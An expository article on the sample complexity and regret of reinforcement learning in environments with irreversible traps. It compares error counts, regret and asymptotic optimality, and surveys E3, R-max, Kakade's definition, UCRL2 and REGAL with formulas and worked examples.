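# Sample complexity of general reinforcement learning without ergodicity assumptions

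## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, its environment responds, and a numerical reward indicates how well things went. The agent does not know at first how the environment responds to its actions, so it has to experiment, and some experiments will turn out badly. A typical theorem bounds the number of mistakes an agent makes before it acts nearly as well as one that knew the environment from the start.

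Most of these theorems assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. That is reasonable for a chess program, which can start a new game after losing one, but much less so for a robot that could drive off a pier. General reinforcement learning drops this assumption, along with the more familiar one that the present state of the world contains everything relevant to the future. The environment may respond to the whole past, and a single action may rule out every good outcome. Theorists have still proved bounds on mistakes in this setting, but what those bounds mean depends on how one counts a mistake that ruins everything after it.

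### The interaction loop

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of actions, observations and rewards so far. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) defines an environment μ as a collection of probability distributions over the next observation and reward, one for each history and latest action. A policy π is a function from histories to actions. Together, μ and π determine the probability of every possible history.

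Future rewards count for less than present ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy from the history $h_t$ at step t is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \;\middle|\; h_t\right].$$

The optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)$ is the highest value that any policy can attain from history $h_t$. A policy is ε-optimal at $h_t$ if its value there is within ε of this optimum. If γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1−γ) = 100, and the same expression gives the effective horizon, about 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away is discounted to 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away to less than 1 per cent.

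The best-studied special case is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A ladder with infinitely many rungs is an example of what this leaves out. It is a simple case of a construction in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008). The agent starts on the ground and sees only its rewards. It can climb a rung, descend a rung, or collect a reward, which is 1 on the ground and 0 on any rung. Moving gives no reward. After n climbs, the agent must descend n times before it can collect a reward of 1 again, so each number of climbs leads to a different future. No finite set of states, observed or hidden, can distinguish every number of climbs, but an agent that remembers its history can easily do so by counting its moves.

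### Which environments allow a way back

Theorists classify finite MDPs by which states can be reached from which others. Under a fixed policy, the states an agent visits form a Markov chain, and a recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves after entering and keeps revisiting. An MDP is ergodic, as defined in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), if every fixed policy produces a chain with a single recurrent class and no states outside it. It is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) attributes the difference to the quantifiers, "every" policy versus "some" policy. For example, suppose there are two rooms and an agent can either stay where it is or switch rooms. This MDP is communicating because the agent can always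 reach the other room, but it is not ergodic because an agent that always stays never sees the other room. A weakly communicating MDP consists of a communicating set of states and possibly some extra states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

MDPs with permanent mistakes fall outside these classes, and the term "multichain", which is used for them, has several meanings. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses it for any MDP in which at least one fixed policy produces two or more recurrent classes. The two rooms are multichain by this definition, although nothing in them is irreversible. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses it for the class that contains all the others. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition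 relevant to permanent mistakes, in which a multichain MDP may have states that the agent cannot reach from other states.

"Ergodic" also has a looser meaning, which Ryabko and Hutter apply to any MDP in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. This is close to "communicating". When Lattimore and colleagues write that they avoid ergodicity assumptions, they mean both the loose condition and the strict one. Their environments may contain traps, which are sets of histories from which high reward cannot be reached.

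None of these definitions carries over directly to environments that depend on the whole past, since no history ever occurs twice. What an agent needs back after a mistake is in any case the prospect of reward, and it does not much matter in which state it finds that prospect. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, turn this into a formal condition. An environment ν is recoverable if

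$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step t, and they rescale values to lie between 0 and 1. Both terms contain the optimal value, that is, the best the agent can still do from step t onwards. They differ in who produced the history. On the left the optimal policy $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$ did so, and on the right an arbitrary policy π, with the supremum picking out the worst one. So however badly the agent has behaved for t−1 steps, a switch to optimal play at step t must leave it almost as well off as if it had played optimally throughout, and the shortfall must vanish as t grows.

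The condition is stronger than it looks, because it depends on the discounting. Suppose the worst mistake in some finite MDP takes ten unrewarded steps to undo, after which the agent again earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the mistake loses the agent 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10 per cent, of the attainable value. This loss never shrinks with time, so the MDP is not recoverable, although every mistake in it is temporary. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to discount schemes whose effective horizon grows with time. If the reward at step t has weight $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows roughly like √t, and the same mistake loses the agent about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and half a per cent at step 1,000,000. Whenever the horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating finite MDP is recoverable, even if the agent observes its state only partially.

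The ladder contains no trap, because high reward is always within reach. It also satisfies a condition that Ryabko and Hutter had earlier named recoverability, which requires that the best long-run average reward (strictly, its upper limit) is still attainable after any finite sequence of actions. But an agent that has climbed for t−1 steps needs t−1 more to come down. Under geometric discounting, this multiplies its attainable value by γ to the power t−1, which tends to zero as t grows, so the ladder fails the 2016 condition by the largest possible margin.

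### Ergodic rewards

A separate literature uses "ergodic" for a property of rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average reward along one infinitely long run equals the average over infinitely many runs at a single step. Their main example is an agent that repeatedly bets all its wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Averaged over many agents, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply an agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost every agent ends up near zero while a few very large fortunes keep the average growing.

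A reward process can be ergodic even when the environment is not communicating. A robot that breaks its only motor on the first step of every run, and earns 0 from then on, has an ergodic reward process because all the averages are zero, but its environment is far from communicating. There is a partial link from communicating environments to ergodic rewards, since Baumann and colleagues prove that a finite chain with a single recurrent class and no fixed cycle gives ergodic rewards in the long run.

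Traps are one way to break that link. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed on each trip, or a longer safe route. The short route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that keeps taking the short route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. They ask which quantity the agent should maximise when averages over runs mislead. In sample-complexity theory, the objective is already fixed as the expected discounted sum, and the question is how fast an agent can learn to maximise it. "Without ergodicity" in that theory refers to what the agent can still reach.

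### Three ways to keep score

The sample complexity of a policy starts from a count of bad steps:

$$L(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left[\,V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)>\varepsilon\,\right],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The sample complexity is the smallest number Λ such that, with high probability, L does not exceed Λ, whichever environment in the class is the true one. Researchers first developed counts of this kind for finite MDPs. In the formula both values start from $h_t$, the history that the agent itself has produced. An agent therefore incurs an error at step t only if it does worse than it still could.

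Regret uses a different point of comparison. After m steps it is

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t\right],$$

with no discounting. The reference policy π′ starts where the agent started and then goes its own way, so it never has to live with the agent's mistakes. Leike and colleagues count a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than m, which means that the average loss per step goes to zero. The word alone does not settle which comparison a paper makes. As Plaut and colleagues point out, some authors define a "regret" along the agent's own sequence of states, and a guarantee of that kind belongs with the error counts.

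Asymptotic optimality requires only that $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$ converge to zero along the agent's own history. Versions of it differ in strength, depending on whether the convergence must hold with probability 1, in expectation, or only on average over time. It sets no rate of convergence, so an agent can satisfy it and still act badly for an arbitrarily long time.

These scores can disagree even when every mistake can be undone. Leike and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. The agent pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps its regret is only 20. But the bad pulls never stop, so its count of non-optimal steps is infinite for any ε below 1, and its value never settles at the optimum. Low regret therefore does not guarantee a finite error count. When mistakes are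 permanent, a finite error count does not guarantee low regret either, and much more reward can be lost.

### Heaven or Hell

The standard example goes back at least to Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). An agent has two actions and faces one of two possible environments. In one environment, taking action 0 at the first step brings reward 1 forever, and taking action 1 brings reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Later actions have no effect. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

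Suppose the agent picks the wrong action. At step 1 the optimal value is 100 (with γ = 0.99) and the agent's value is 0, so the step counts as an error. From step 2 on, the agent is in Hell, where every policy earns 0. The optimal value from its present history is then also 0, so the agent counts as optimal at every later step.

| | Right first action | Wrong first action |
|---|---|---|
| Non-optimal steps | 0 | 1 |
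| Regret after T steps | 0 | T |
| Asymptotically optimal | yes | yes |
| Discounted value lost, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 100 |

The error count behaves even more strangely when the choice comes later. Suppose the agent first walks down an unrewarded corridor of, say, 1,000 steps, following a policy that will take the wrong door at the end. The policy's value is already too low as the agent approaches the door, because value depends on the policy's future actions. For ε = 0.1, about 690 steps count as errors, all at or before the door.

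No algorithm can avoid this loss. The agent has no data before its first action, so it must choose that action the same way in both environments. If it picks action 0 with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is (1−p)T in one environment and pT in the other. These add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one environment, even if the agent has unlimited memory and computing power. A prior that favours one environment lowers the expected loss if the prior is right, but the T/2 bound on the worst case still holds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, concludes more generally that the full reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, because an agent can fall into a trap it cannot escape. To avoid the loss, the agent needs information or help that it cannot safely get by exploring: a guarantee that the environment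 is recoverable, prior knowledge of which actions are safe, or a mentor who can show it the right action.

However, the same pair of environments is about as easy as a learning problem can be when judged by the number of errors. Its sample complexity is 1, and any policy achieves this. An error bound and a regret bound can therefore seem to contradict each other even though both hold for the same agent in the same environments.

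When Hutter introduced his version of the error count, he argued that counting one wrong decision instead of T lost rewards is "in a sense" fairer, since one should not blame an agent too much for a choice it had too little information to make. This seems right for Heaven or Hell as it stands, but the count is just as lenient when the agent could easily have got the information. Suppose a third action, looking, gives reward 0 for one step and reveals the good door. A cautious agent looks first and then walks into Heaven. Its value at step 1 is 99 against an optimum of 100, so for any ε below 1 it incurs one error, and its regret is 1. A reckless agent picks a door blindly, and incurs no error if it is lucky and one if it is not. By the error count the reckless agent is never worse than the cautious one and sometimes better, although it loses everything in one of the two environments. The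 cautious agent has the lower worst-case regret, which matches how most people would rank the two.

Plaut and colleagues reject measures of this kind for high-stakes uses because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Some of the researchers who proved the positive results have made similar criticisms. Leike and colleagues advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because once an agent is in a trap all actions are equally bad and hence optimal. Lattimore and colleagues observe that in some classes of environments an agent would minimize its errors by jumping into a trap on purpose. Suppose a room has N slot machines of unknown quality and a door known to lead to Hell. Finding a good machine may take a number of errors that grows with N, while walking through the door takes only one. They call this a failure of the criterion and note that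 their own algorithm does not behave that way, but the bound they prove for it still only limits the number of errors. It restricts how long the agent does worse than it still could, but not how much achievable reward the agent has already lost.

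## Finite Markov environments, 1998 to 2012

Researchers first proved bounds on errors for finite MDPs in which the agent can see its state. In these MDPs, the agent can learn about an action by trying it again whenever it returns to the same state and recording what happens. The proofs bound how many such trials the agent needs. They don't assume the agent can always return to a state, so they also cover MDPs with traps, although their guarantees there are weak.

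### E3

Earlier guarantees for general MDPs were asymptotic or relied on extra assumptions. Q-learning, for instance, converges to the right values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this result does not show how to arrange the visits or how long convergence takes. Fiechter's 1994 algorithm had a finite bound but needed the ability to reset the agent to a starting state. Kearns and Singh (1998) removed this requirement with E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), which learns in a single unbroken run. The journal version, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), bounds the number of actions and the computing time by polynomials in the number of states, the horizon and the desired accuracy.

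E3 divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there. A state becomes known after m visits, where m is large enough that the estimated transition probabilities are accurate with high probability. With S states, the agent therefore spends at most S × m steps in unknown states, however long it runs. In the proof, m grows with the fourth power of S × T × G/ε, where T is the horizon and G the largest possible return over T steps. For ten states, T = 100, G = 100 and ε = 1, this is 10²⁰ before constants. Kearns and Singh only wanted a polynomial bound, so they did not try to make m small.

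In a known state, the agent plans with a model of the known part of the MDP, in which a single absorbing state represents all unknown states. It computes one policy that maximises reward over the next T steps, assigning zero reward to the absorbing state, and another that maximises the probability of reaching the absorbing state. The "Explore or Exploit Lemma" guarantees that either the first policy is near-optimal or the second has at least a fixed minimum probability of reaching an unknown state. The paths that the best policy in the real MDP might follow either stay among known states or leave them. If the staying paths contribute less than the optimum minus α, the leaving paths must contribute at least α. Since no path yields more than G, the leaving paths have a total probability of at least α/G. With G = 100 and α = 0.5, each attempt to explore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of reaching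 an unknown state.

### Average reward and "youthful mistakes"

If the goal is a high long-run average reward, E3 also needs a mixing time, which is roughly the time a policy takes to approach its long-run average. Kearns and Singh give a two-state example. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and at each step has a small probability Δ of moving to a state where it receives reward R forever. The long-run average is R, but the agent has to wait about 1/Δ steps before it receives any reward, and no learning algorithm can shorten the wait. Kearns and Singh therefore compare E3 only with policies that mix within T steps. E3 then runs long enough for its later rewards to outweigh what it lost while learning.

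Discounting rules out this kind of recovery because early rewards carry most of the weight, so a discounted agent cannot make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes". The discounted version of E3 instead guarantees that, after a polynomial number of steps, the agent halts in some state with a policy whose value from that state is within ε of the optimum. This guarantee involves no mixing time and holds unmodified for multichain MDPs, but it does not restrict where the agent halts. If the agent has entered a trap where every policy earns 0, any policy satisfies the guarantee.

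For average reward in multichain MDPs, Kearns and Singh suggest either adopting the same kind of guarantee or comparing the agent with each policy's average reward from its worst starting state. The second option is also undemanding when there are traps. If the MDP contains even one inescapable state with reward 0, every policy has a worst-case average of 0, so the agent only has to achieve an average of 0.

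### R-max

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2001, replaces E3's two plans with one. Strehl, Li and Littman describe a version for discounted rewards in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009). Until the agent has tried a state-action pair m times, R-max assigns the pair the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ). After m trials, it calculates the pair's value from estimated rewards and transition probabilities. The agent always takes the action with the highest assigned value, which leads it to try unfamiliar actions without a separate rule for exploration.

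This optimism makes R-max efficient, but it also leads the agent into traps. Suppose a room has two actions. Staying pays 0.9, and a door leads to a state with no exit and no reward. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 90. If the agent begins by staying, then after m trials R-max still assigns the untried door a value of 100. It values staying at 0.9 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.9, because the agent can take the door at the next step. The door has the higher value, so the agent walks through it.

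E3 offers hardly more protection against dangerous actions. When the agent does not know the optimal return in advance, Kearns and Singh's basic solution has it explore every state it can reach in a reasonable time before exploiting anything. They suggest mixing in more exploitation for practical use, but that only delays the first time the agent tries a dangerous action.

### Kakade's definition

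In his doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) found the difference between E3's two guarantees somewhat artificial and thought that mixing times seemed irrelevant to how the algorithm behaves. He used one measure for both cases, the number of steps at which the agent fails to act near-optimally, and called it the sample complexity of exploration. For discounted rewards, this is the error count L applied to a finite MDP. It counts the steps at which $V^{\pi}(c_t)$ is more than ε below $V^{*}(s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the agent's path up to step t and $s_t$ is the state it has reached. The agent's value is that of the whole learning algorithm, including any exploring it has yet to do. The optimal value depends only on the current state because the environment is Markov.

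Kakade judged the agent from its current state, over a planning horizon shorter than the full run, because he thought an agent that does not know its environment could not be expected to meet a much stronger standard. To maximise total reward over a run of given length, the agent would have to find the best policy for the whole run using only the observations from that run, which he considered unreasonable. Assuming a known probability distribution over MDPs would make the problem well defined, but usually intractable to compute. The agent also cannot be expected to act well from every state, since it may never see some of them.

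For R-max, the number of errors under this definition has a bound that does not depend on the length of the run, so errors make up a tiny fraction of the steps in a long enough run. Kakade is explicit that concluding from this that the agent earns nearly the optimal reward requires additional ergodicity assumptions. Without them, the agent may act near-optimally at almost every step but in states where little reward is available. Strehl and colleagues, who restate the definition, also point out that it does not limit when the errors occur or how bad they are.

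The agent in the room shows how little this can constrain. With ε = 1 and m = 1,000, a step counts as an error if the coming walk through the door lowers the agent's value at that step by more than 1. About 450 steps meet this condition, the last being the walk itself, and raising m to a million would not change that number. The agent makes no errors behind the door, although it has permanently given up a reward of 0.9 per step.

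### Counting visits

The proof that R-max makes few errors shows why connectivity is unnecessary. Strehl and colleagues give a general form of the proof, which follows Kakade's. A state-action pair is called unknown until the agent has tried it m times, and H is the effective horizon, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof considers, at each step, the probability that the agent will try an unknown pair within the next H steps.

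If this probability is below ε(1−γ)/2, the agent will almost certainly remain among known pairs until discounting makes later rewards negligible. Its estimates for those pairs are accurate, so its plan has nearly the same value in the real environment as in the model. Because R-max overestimates the value of unknown pairs, the value in the model is at least about as high as the true optimum. The agent is therefore near-optimal. The theorem's bound is 4ε rather than ε, which only changes constants.

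If the probability is higher, the agent may be making an error, but it also has a reasonable chance of learning something. With S states and A actions, it can try unknown pairs at most SAm times in its whole life. The situation resembles tossing a coin that lands heads with probability at least ε(1−γ)/2 but can land heads only SAm times: with high probability, the tosses run out. Each toss covers H steps, which gives

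$$\text{errors}\;\lesssim\; SAm\times\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\times H .$$

For R-max, m is of the order of $S/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$, so the bound is about $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$.

SAm is an upper bound, and the argument doesn't require the agent to reach it. If a mistake cuts the agent off from half of the MDP, it will never complete its trials there, but the state-action pairs it can no longer reach cause no further errors, because $V^{*}(s_t)$ only includes rewards that are still attainable. An irreversible step can even lower the total number of errors by leaving the agent less to learn. The timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Kakade's thesis with removing the mixing-time assumption. The change in the point of comparison made this possible, since the algorithm stayed much the same.

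By contrast, average-reward regret does need connectivity. As Bartlett and Tewari (2009) note in *REGAL*, the agent may otherwise be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

### Upper and lower bounds

Much of the work after Kakade went into reducing the number of errors. The factor S² in the R-max bound comes from estimating a probability for each combination of state, action and next state. Strehl and colleagues analyse R-max alongside delayed Q-learning, which estimates only one value for each state-action pair. It updates that value after every m trials of the pair, using their average. This reduces S² to S but raises the powers of 1/ε and 1/(1−γ) in the bound.

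Lattimore and Hutter (2012) reduced the dependence on the horizon in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*. They report two intermediate results, a bound that Szita and Szepesvári published in 2010 and an unpublished one that Auer presented in 2011. Their own algorithm maintains a set of MDPs consistent with the data and follows the optimal policy of the most favourable one.

| Result | Errors, ignoring constants and logarithms | Applies to |
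|---|---|---|
| R-max, in Strehl and colleagues | $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ | all finite MDPs |
| Delayed Q-learning, in Strehl and colleagues | $SA/(\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8)$ | all finite MDPs |
| Szita and Szepesvári | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6)$ | all finite MDPs |
| Auer | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ | all finite MDPs |
| Lattimore and Hutter, general | $S^2A/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ | all finite MDPs |
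| Lattimore and Hutter, restricted | $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ | at most two possible next states per action |

With γ = 0.99, reducing the exponent of 1/(1−γ) from 6 to 3 divides the bound by a million.

Lattimore and Hutter obtained their last improvement, a factor of 1/(1−γ), by taking variance into account. Suppose an agent stays in a rewarding state with probability p at each step, where p is greater than γ. An error in the estimate of p produces an error about 1/(1−γ)² times as large in the estimated value. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard choice, bounds the error in p after n visits by roughly 1/√n whatever p is, and so requires about 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) visits. But the probability of an event that nearly always happens is easier to estimate than that of a coin toss, because its variance is smaller. Bernstein's inequality uses this variance, p(1−p), which is less than 1−γ here,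 and so reduces the number of visits to about 1/(ε²(1−γ)³).

Lattimore and Hutter's proof requires that each action in a state lead to at most two possible next states. An agent can convert any finite MDP to this form by replacing each action with a tree of two-way branches, but the extra states add a factor of about S to the bound. They thought the restriction was probably unnecessary.

They also proved a lower bound of order $SA/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3)$ times log(1/δ), up to constants inside the logarithm. For any policy, including one that remembers its whole history, there is an MDP in which it makes at least this many errors with probability at least δ. The proof uses a theorem about multi-armed bandits that requires ε and δ to be small. Since the MDP used in the proof satisfies the two-state restriction, the upper and lower bounds match in the restricted case up to logarithmic factors.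 For general MDPs, the main remaining gap was a factor of S.

The hard MDP has a waiting state, a decision state, a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays 0. The agent waits for about 1/(1−γ) steps before it reaches the decision state. There, every action leads to the good or the bad state with equal probability, except for one action that is better by 16ε(1−γ). The agent stays in the good or bad state for a long time and then goes back to waiting. To find the slightly better action, it has to try each one about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) times. The waiting state supplies the remaining factor of 1/(1−γ). All actions are equivalent there, but an agent that is going to choose badly already has too low a value, so its waiting steps count as errors too. (This four-state example shows the dependence on A, ε and γ. Strehl and colleagues had already proved a lower bound that grows with S, of order (SA/ε²)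 log(S/δ).)

The lower bound depends on this MDP having no absorbing states. The agent accumulates errors because it keeps returning to the decision state. If it could not leave the bad state, it would make no further errors and receive no further rewards after first entering it. The hardest environments, measured by number of errors, are therefore ones that give the agent many more chances.

### Regret along the agent's own path

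An error count treats a loss of 2ε and a loss of everything alike. He and colleagues (2021) and Liu and Su (2021) study a measure for discounted MDPs that takes the size of each shortfall into account:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{*}(s_t)-V^{\pi}(c_t)\right].$$

They call this regret, but the states $s_t$ are those the agent itself visits, so the measure is closely related to Kakade's. If the sum is at most R after T steps, the agent has made fewer than R/ε errors. Conversely, an agent with Λ errors has a sum of at most Λ/(1−γ) + εT, since each error adds at most 1/(1−γ) and each remaining step adds at most ε.

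For the same reason, it puts little penalty on entering a trap. In Heaven or Hell with γ = 0.99, a wrong first action adds 100 to the sum and nothing afterwards. The agent that leaves its room accumulates less than 9,000 in total, however long it waits beforehand, because its shortfalls form the series 90 + 90γ + 90γ² and so on. Over the next million steps, it loses about 900,000 in undiscounted reward compared with a reference agent that stays in the room. The sum along the agent's own path, divided by T, still goes to zero. A bound of this kind better reflects how bad the agent's decisions were at the time, but it does not limit how much reward the agent loses in the long run because of them.

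### Why visits cannot be counted in general

All of these bounds depend on the number of states, and their proofs require the agent to try the same state-action pairs repeatedly. Neither the bounds nor the proofs apply to environments whose responses depend on the whole history. No history occurs twice, so if each history is treated as a state, there are infinitely many states and the agent tries each history-action pair at most once.

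R-max would never learn anything in such an environment. For any m above 1, every state-action pair would stay unknown, so every action would keep its maximal value of 1/(1−γ) and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. To learn from experience, an agent has to assume that what happened after one history is informative about others. Lattimore and colleagues do this by starting from a class of candidate environments and eliminating those whose predicted rewards differ too much from the rewards the agent receives.

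## Regret and connectivity, 2009 to 2026

Regret, unlike an error count, keeps growing while the agent gets back from a poor part of an MDP, even by the best route, because the reference policy is collecting good rewards elsewhere. A regret bound therefore has to depend on how long getting back can take.

The results in this line of work mostly concern undiscounted rewards. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. If ρ* is the highest gain any policy can achieve, the regret after T steps is

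$$T\rho^{*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t .$$

### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured connectivity by the diameter of an MDP,

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

The diameter D is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent uses the fastest policy for each pair. Two rooms with an open door between them have a diameter of 1. If the door opens on average once in a hundred attempts, the diameter is 100, and if it locks permanently behind the agent, the diameter is infinite. A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating.

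The diameter replaced the mixing time used in the analyses of E3 and R-max. Jaksch and colleagues calculate that the error bounds of those two algorithms translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best. The regret bound based on the diameter is of order √T, and the agent does not need to know the diameter.

### UCRL2

UCRL2 achieves this by applying the optimism of R-max to a set of candidate MDPs. At the start of each episode, it estimates the mean reward and transition probabilities of every state-action pair from all the data so far, then forms the set of MDPs consistent with these estimates. If a pair has been tried N times by step t, its mean reward in a candidate MDP must lie within roughly √(log t / N) of the estimate. The absolute differences between its transition probabilities and their estimates, summed over all next states, must be at most roughly √(S log t / N), where S is the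 number of states. With high probability, the set contains the true MDP.

UCRL2 selects the MDP in the set with the highest attainable gain, together with a policy that is nearly optimal for it. It finds them with a form of value iteration in which the agent can choose the unknown transition probabilities. Each iteration moves as much probability as the data allow towards the most valuable next state. The agent then follows the resulting policy until it has doubled its number of trials of some state-action pair, which ends the episode. There are at most about SA log₂(8T/SA) episodes in T steps, so the agent rarely changes policy.

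If the optimistic MDP is correct about the pairs the agent visits, the policy earns about what the MDP predicts, which is at least ρ* up to a small approximation error. The agent loses reward only when the predictions are wrong, and then it collects data that correct them. An error in a transition probability matters in proportion to how much better one next state can be than another. Here the proof uses the diameter. No state can be worth more than D rewards more than any other, because an agent in the worse state could travel to the better one in D steps on average and miss at most D rewards on the way. Adding up the errors over all pairs and steps gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

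$$\text{regret}\;\leq\;34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)} .$$

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, that takes about 530 million steps for D = 10 and about 64 billion for D = 100. As with E3, the constants are far too large for practical use, but regret does depend on D.

### What happens as the diameter grows

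Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP with diameter D in which the expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT},$$

provided T is at least DSA and the MDP is not too small. They build it from many copies of a two-state MDP. One state pays 0, the other pays 1, and the agent moves between them with a probability of about 4/D per step. A single action in a single copy has a slightly better chance of leading to the paying state. The agent has to find it among a number of candidates proportional to SA, and because moves between the two states are rare, most steps give it little information.

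For any fixed T, setting D = T/(SA) makes the lower bound on regret 0.015T, which is linear in T. No algorithm therefore has a sublinear regret bound that covers all communicating MDPs at once. In any particular communicating MDP, UCRL2's average loss per step still goes to zero, but this can take arbitrarily long if D is unbounded.

A communicating MDP can still have high regret for a long time, as a modified version of Heaven or Hell shows. Give the agent an extra action in both places that returns it to the start with probability one in a million. The MDP is now communicating, with a diameter of about a million, and an agent that picks the wrong door loses about a million rewards before it gets out. Over the first thousand steps, the problem is practically the same as the original, and every algorithm still has an expected regret of nearly T/2 in one of the two environments. The original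 problem is the limit in which the return probability is zero. Its diameter and UCRL2 bound are both infinite, and the linear regret never ends.

### REGAL and the span of the bias

A large diameter does not always mean that mistakes are expensive. A slow journey costs little if the agent earns almost as much on the way. Bartlett and Tewari therefore replaced the diameter with a quantity measured in rewards. The bias h(s) of a policy is the expected total by which its rewards from state s onwards exceed its gain. The difference h(s) − h(s′) is the total advantage of starting in s instead of s′. The span of the optimal bias h* is its largest value minus its smallest,

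$$\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})=\max_s h^{*}(s)-\min_s h^{*}(s),$$

or the total cost of being in the worst state when one could have been in the best.

In a simplified version of an example in Bartlett and Tewari, an agent starts in a state with reward 0.9 per step, where every action has a 1 per cent chance of moving it to an absorbing state with reward 1 per step. The agent waits 100 steps on average and loses 0.1 at each, so the span is 10. The diameter is infinite because the agent can never return to the first state. The MDP is weakly communicating, and its irreversible step increases the agent's reward. In weakly communicating MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter, by the same argument about travel time that the UCRL2 proof uses.

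REGAL builds a set of plausible MDPs much as UCRL2 does, but selects the one that maximises the gain minus C times the span. This favours MDPs in which the agent can recover from a bad state without losing much reward. With the right C for each episode, REGAL's regret is of order sp(h*) S√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. However, the right C depends on how often the agent will visit each state-action pair during the episode, which the agent cannot know in advance.

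A workable variant, REGAL.C, instead requires an upper limit H on the span as an input. It considers only MDPs whose span is at most H and has regret of order HS√(AT). Supplying H amounts to assuming that the agent will never lose more than H in total reward by being in a bad state. The agent can then stop looking for a highly rewarding state that it has never seen and could reach only with a tiny probability, because such a state would make the span exceed H.

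Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a third variant, REGAL.D, which was meant to need no such assumption. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in its proof. The proof replaces the actual length of an episode with a guess that is at least as large, but in a term with a minus sign, which reverses the inequality. Fruit and colleagues tried and failed to repair the proof, and conjectured that penalising the span may not be enough for learning when the diameter is infinite.

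### Unreachable states

An MDP can have an infinite diameter without posing any danger to the agent. Fruit and colleagues point out that designers often include impossible states in a problem's description. In a standard taxi simulation, the states are all combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of these 500 states can never occur from any permitted start. In the video game Breakout, a wall with a hole in the middle looks like a valid screen, but the player cannot produce it from a dense wall.

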